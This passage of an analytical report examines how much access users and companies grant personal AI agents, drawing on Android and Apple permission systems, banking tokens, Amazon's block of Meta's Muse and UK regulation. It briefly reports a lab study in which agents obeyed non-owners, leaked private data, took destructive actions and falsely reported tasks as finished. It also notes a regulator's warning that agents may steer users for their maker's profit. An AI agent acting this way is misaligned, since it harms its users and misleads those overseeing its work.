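Almost everyone in these stories is an investor, a founder, an engineer or a professional reviewer. They got access early, and they have followers or editors who pass their complaints on. A retired teacher whose agent sent the wrong email to a cousin would probably apologize to the cousin and not publicize the mistake. Someone whose agent has renewed a prescription every month without trouble has nothing to post. As a result, failures and enthusiasm both reach the public far more often than ordinary use does.

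These cases also don't show how often such incidents happen. By the end of September, people had downloaded Muse 3 million times, according to the Guardian. If one download in 10,000 had led to an experience like Robb's, there would have been 300 such experiences, compared with three at a rate of one in a million. Either number is enough for a news story, but the two rates would justify very different amounts of caution. Singleton's remark implies that Meta had received similar complaints, but it doesn't reveal how many.

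Reports of how users responded have the same problem. People are more likely to post about deleting an account than about leaving an agent connected because disconnecting it is a nuisance. The prominence of people like Cohen may therefore make withdrawal seem more common than it is.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching agents from the beginning in a laboratory. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents email, file storage and the ability to run programs, then interacted with them as both ordinary users and attackers. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information or took destructive actions, and some reported a task as finished when it wasn't. The study shows that the failures in users' posts aren't just misunderstandings by careless people. But it doesn't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking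 for failures and chose the most telling ones to describe.

### Normalization of deviance

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that people and companies know a model's output is unreliable, but they see it work day after day, mistake the absence of a disaster for security, and drop their checks one by one. He is applying an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, which she used to describe NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights, but each of those shuttles had come home safely, and NASA gradually came to accept damage that the design was never supposed to allow.

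If he is right, users' caution should fall during quiet periods even without competition from rivals. Small failures that do no harm should not restore it, since on his account people read a near miss as a sign that the system can cope.

Yue's case fits the first prediction. She wrote that weeks of success on a test inbox had made her overconfident, and she then gave the agent access to her real inbox, which was more valuable. But a careful person would also try a tool on a test inbox first. Hers was too small to reveal the problem, so her mistake was as much a flawed test as a decline in caution.

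Robb's case doesn't fit, because his trouble began within a day of handing over the sale, before habit could have dulled his judgment. Stanton's case contradicts the second prediction, because she disconnected after one harmless email. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero," she wrote. Bhatia took the unapproved email as a warning and changed his instructions, but he kept the connection. He might have stopped minding if a second and third email had gone out without harm, but a month is too short to tell.

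In the cases where we know what users did next, they regained at least some of their caution after the incident. The opposite happened with the shuttle's seals. One likely reason is that the user who saw the warning also stood to bear the loss and could act alone, by pressing a button. NASA had a launch schedule, and the engineers who worried about the seals couldn't stop a launch by themselves.

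The argument may apply better to vendors, which resemble NASA more closely. OpenAI loosened several restrictions on its agents in the year after its security chief called prompt injection unsolved. Better defenses may have justified each step. If they didn't, the company might not have noticed, because it would still have seen a year without a public disaster, and a rival's launch would have given it a reason not to check too closely.

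Renewed caution among users may not last either, as the experiment with programmers and hidden defects suggested. Robb, Stanton and Cohen made their decisions within days of being annoyed. If they have reconnected an agent, their reasons would be more informative than their original complaints. They might cite better controls, months of hearing that friends' agents had caused no problems, or a restaurant table they couldn't book without one.

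## Earlier permission systems, and attempts to limit access

The people who disconnected an agent after a bad experience each acted alone. Similar disputes over access to phones and banks took place years earlier, and in several of them the system's operator changed the terms for everyone at once. Comparing behavior before and after those changes gives some idea of which limits work, although none of the older apps could act as freely as an agent.

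### Android's take-it-or-leave-it list

Early Android apps requested all their permissions at installation. After pressing "Download," the user saw a page listing what the app could access, such as contacts or text messages, and had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and users saw the ones an app requested at no other point in the process.

Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether people used this page. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and they interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps on their own phones. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Among the 25, 42% didn't know permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

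The 3% figure probably understates how much people understood. For example, the right answer about the camera permission was to tick all four options, because any app could already view and edit the photo library without asking, which the researchers themselves discovered only later. In the smaller study, 24% had a competent if imperfect understanding, and 20% could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by complaining in user reviews. An app that asked for too much could then lose customers even though most of them never read the permission list.

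The old permissions page made it easy for users to grant more access than they were comfortable with. Most never checked the list against any limit of their own, and those who did and disliked one item had to accept it or go without the app.

### Asking at the moment of use

In 2015, Android 6.0 moved permission requests from installation to the moment an app needs access. An app written for it asks for the camera when the user first tries to take a picture, and the user can refuse and keep the app. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs*, followed 157 users for six weeks and asked for their reasons right after each decision. The users accepted 84% of requests, with refusal rates ranging from 10% for the microphone to 23% for the calendar. Under the old system, they could not have refused any of these requests without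 giving up the app.

Participants were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted. They may have granted the other 10% reluctantly, even though they were not competing with anyone.

A request at the moment of use is also easier to judge. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) studied 1,719 people in ten countries for *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions*. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected. They refused about half as often when the app explained the request. Explanations can help companies as much as users, since an incomplete explanation may still reassure people.

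Phone-style permission prompts work badly for agents. A phone app requests permission while its user is looking at the screen, but an agent that works overnight has to wait until morning or get permission in advance. A company could lose customers over that delay if its rivals don't require permission, and more prompts cause more approval fatigue.

Another of Android's changes might suit agents better. Since Android 11, released in 2020, phones have withdrawn permissions from apps their owners haven't opened for months. In the earlier example of a two-month apartment search, letting the connections expire three months after the search ended would cut the user's net loss from $660 to $90. The timer would have to depend on the user's activity, not the agent's, because a forgotten agent may keep checking the user's inbox.

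### Apple's tracking rule

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites unless the user found the setting that stopped it. Apple then required apps to get permission first through a standard prompt, and barred them from withholding features from anyone who refused.

Estimates of how many people agreed to tracking vary, partly because the companies making them have data from different apps. About a year after the change, the analytics company Flurry put the share at roughly a quarter of users worldwide. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, reported close to half, but only among people who had seen a prompt. Both companies are independent of Apple but serve app makers and advertisers. By either estimate, most people refused tracking, whereas most had left it on before the change. That many people are unlikely to have changed their minds about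 tracking in a year, so their earlier acceptance probably reflected the default.

Unlike restraint by a single firm, the rule bound all rivals. Suppose two weather apps each earn $1.00 a month per user with tracking and 60 cents without. If one gives up tracking alone, its rival has 40 cents more per user to spend on features and advertising, and may take its customers, who would then be tracked anyway. If both apps have to ask and three-quarters of users refuse, each earns 70 cents. Both earn less, but neither gains an advantage over the other. A helmet rule would have worked the same way for Schelling's hockey players.

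Applied to agents, a rule like Apple's would address the first step in the argument, that companies compete by widening access. Apple's rule did affect companies. In February 2022, Meta told investors it expected the rule to reduce its revenue by about $10 billion that year.

It also harmed competition, because Apple sells advertising too. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted the rule's aim but objected to how Apple had carried it out, because other companies' apps had to show users more than one consent screen while Apple required less of its own apps. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million that December.

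iPhone users who refused tracking lost almost nothing, since the weather app still showed the weather, but an agent can't sort an inbox it isn't allowed to access. A similar prompt for agents would therefore produce far fewer refusals, so the 2021 refusal rates don't apply to agents.

Earlier permission systems may be a better guide to whether people would let companies train models on their data, since an agent can send an email without its maker later training on it. *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, from the campaign group Privacy International, argues that OpenAI should train only on the data of people who opt in, whether or not they pay. If every agent company had to ask first and couldn't penalize refusal, many people would probably say no to the training that Instinct and Meta now do by default.

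### From bank passwords to tokens

Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their online banking passwords. The app, or a data company working for it, signed in as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the page, a practice called screen scraping. Some customers may not have realized what they had handed over. In 2021, Plaid, one of these data companies, agreed to pay $58 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of imitating banks' sign-in pages and collecting more data than it needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

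Tokens replaced many of those passwords. The app sends the customer to the bank's own site, where the customer signs in and chooses what to share. The bank then gives the app a token, a long code that works only for the accounts and actions the customer chose.

| | Stored password | Token |
|---|---|---|
| What the app can do | Whatever the customer can do online | What the customer chose |
| How long it lasts | Until the customer changes the password | Until a date the bank sets, or until someone cancels it |
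| How to stop one app | Change the password, which stops every app | Cancel that app's token |
| What the bank sees | What looks like the customer | The name of the app |

The Financial Data Exchange, an industry group that maintains a standard for such connections, counted more than 100 million of them in North America by 2025. The number of people using them was smaller, because one customer can have several.

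American banks and data companies mostly negotiated this change among themselves, and banks could block apps to get better terms. In 2019, PNC customers found they could no longer link their accounts to the payment app Venmo through Plaid. PNC cited security and pointed them to Zelle, a competing service. The security concern may well have been genuine, but the block also favored Zelle, which PNC partly owned.

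In 2017, Britain's competition authority instead ordered the nine largest banks to build standard connections. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a comparable rule in October 2024. Banks would have had to share a customer's data free of charge at the customer's request. Companies receiving the data could have collected only what they reasonably needed for the service, and would have had to ask the customer for permission again every year. These limits come close to making least privilege a legal requirement.

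Banks sued over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 rule on access to consumers' financial data, and the bureau decided to rewrite it. The bureau reopened the questions of whether banks may charge for the data and who counts as a consumer's representative. The answer to the second could determine whether an AI agent company has any right to the data. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule until it finished the rewrite. JPMorgan Chase had by then agreed with Plaid on fees for access, so a bank can also keep out small apps by charging fees they can't afford.

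Tokens help users stay within their own limits by letting them grant narrow access where they could once grant only broad access. But tokens don't reduce the pressure to grant more, and they work only on sites that have built support for them. A small hotel's website may have only a login form, so an agent that accepts passwords, as Instinct does, can reach more sites than one that uses only tokens. This gives agent companies a competitive reason to revive password sharing, which banks spent years trying to end.

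### Muse for Mac and Apple's store

Apple confines iPhone apps to a sandbox, where they can't interfere with the rest of the phone. Muse for Mac can operate the whole computer, which Apple's Mac App Store either forbids or allows only with special approval that is hard to get, so people have to download the program from the web. Gruber acknowledges that such rules have long frustrated good developers, but he values that people can install anything from the store without worrying about what it might do to their system.

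App store rules limit every outside company to the same access, so none can gain an advantage within the store by asking for more. These limits didn't keep Muse's sandboxed iPhone app from topping the charts. But a sandbox on the phone doesn't protect the user's accounts. Muse reaches email and bank accounts from Meta's servers, so users can give it their whole inbox even though the app can't access other apps' files.

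Because of the rule, Mac users who want the fuller program have to get it outside the App Store, where there are fewer checks. The rule also leaves room in the store for imitations. *Not Muse in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who found that an imitation called Muse AI was the 20th most downloaded program in the Mac App Store while the real Muse was absent. Someone who trusts the store could end up with the imitation. The rule could eventually favor Apple as well, because Siri is part of the operating system and doesn't have to get through the store, but so far Siri does much less than Muse.

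### Amazon's block on Muse

On September 20, 2026, twelve days after Muse launched, Amazon began blocking it. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Meta declined, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Once the block began, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had agreed to as customers.

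Several of Amazon's objections concern access. It complained that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' logins and collected data from their accounts. Deutscher (2026) adds in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* that Muse can open a customer's purchase history if the customer asks. Muse's secure storage doesn't fully answer the complaint about logins, because a company that Amazon never approved still holds the passwords, even if they are hidden from Muse.

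Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly a tenth of its revenue. A person shopping for a stroller scrolls past sponsored listings, but an agent can go straight to the model that fits. By late November, Meta and Amazon were discussing an end to the block, and advertising and search results were two of the main issues. That suggests security was not Amazon's only concern, though the security terms may have been easier to settle. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value."

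Meta has its own commercial interest in gaining access. It apparently plans to charge a commission on purchases made through Muse (Heer, 2026, *Muse Is What Meta Means by 'Personal Superintelligence'*).

Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If it does, no outside agent will have an advantage over another at Amazon, but Amazon's own shopping tools will have an advantage over all of them. In 2025, Amazon itself began testing a feature called Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other companies' websites.

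The block limits what agent companies can offer. A user who wants the cheapest stroller, for example, can't have Muse check the price at Amazon. But there is little sign that the block made users more cautious. Meta's shares rose more than 11% the next day, and a month later more than 10 million people had set up Muse. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Meta announced partnerships with other retailers within days of the block. Retailers that hope to take sales from Amazon have a reason to give agents access on easy terms, so one store's refusal could widen access elsewhere.

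### Whether the agent or its user enters the website

Amazon had already sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a similar agent, the shopping assistant in the Comet browser. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorize such products. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label its assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

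In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon, holding that a customer's permission for an AI assistant to access Amazon's site wasn't enough if Amazon withheld its own, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on August 4. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, and the court took this to mean a person. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, an assistant isn't a person under this reading, so the customer is the one entering Amazon's site, with the assistant's help. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet considered how the CFAA applies to agents. The Ninth Circuit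 sent the case back to the district court and did not require Amazon to let agents in.

Amazon has since relied more on contract law. Constantin reports that Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity on September 21, the day after it began blocking Muse. If the customer is the one who enters the site, the customer may also be breaking its terms, and could conceivably lose their account. The reasoning that protects the agent company may therefore expose the user, as contracts already do for mistaken payments.

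The dispute over labels matters for least privilege because a store that can recognize an agent could let it see products and prices but not a customer's order history. But as long as stores use labels to block agents, a company that labels its agent will lose to one that doesn't. Resy's ban on bots similarly puts diners who obey it at a disadvantage to those who don't. An agreement to give labeled agents limited access would remove that disadvantage.

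### What British regulators have done

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law in the UK, examined agents six months before Muse launched. Its analysis, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and could steer people toward products that earn its maker more. The CMA also expects that people who delegate for a long time may become worse at noticing errors. People who no longer notice mistakes have no reason to object to them, so this could help shift what counts as a normal amount of access, which is the last step in the argument.

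The CMA describes an imaginary shopping and finance agent with suitable safeguards, including mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions and clear liability when the agent goes beyond its instructions. If every company had to ask for that confirmation, none would lose customers by asking. But the example is only an illustration, and the CMA says "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" would be wrong for the UK.

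The CMA also wants to make it easier for agents to get access to users' data, arguing that people who can't move their data and preferences to another agent will be stuck with the one they have. Easy transfers should restrain companies by letting users leave one that asks for too much, but they would also let users hand years of personal history to a new agent in one step.

Some laws already apply. British companies may not mislead or manipulate consumers, or put undue pressure on them, and since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. UK and EU data protection law also forbids companies from collecting more personal data than their purpose requires, but it is hard to say how much is too much for an agent that might be asked to do almost anything.

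Regulators are also considering whether the CMA's special powers over the largest technology companies could apply to agents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*. In October 2025, the CMA brought Apple's and Google's mobile platforms under those powers, so it might be able to act if an app store's rules unfairly favored the store owner's agent.

The CMA works with the UK's finance, data protection and communications regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, published on October 30, 2026, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In November, the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies that bring these agents to market.

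The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed a week later with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as banks. The regulator wants agents to have clear limits, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). Technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, make payments or invest for people, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). That might slow the move from agents that read bank accounts to agents that move money. Meta would also find it easier to comply than a small startup would, so users could end up with fewer agents to choose from. At the start of December, the expectations were less than two weeks old, too recent to have measurably changed what access companies ask for or what users grant.

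Consumer law can address only some of the pressure on users. The CMA has taken action against websites that made false claims of urgency, so a company that invented a rush for apartments to get people to connect their payment cards could be breaking the law. But if apartments really go within seconds to applicants whose agents can pay, the company is free to say so.
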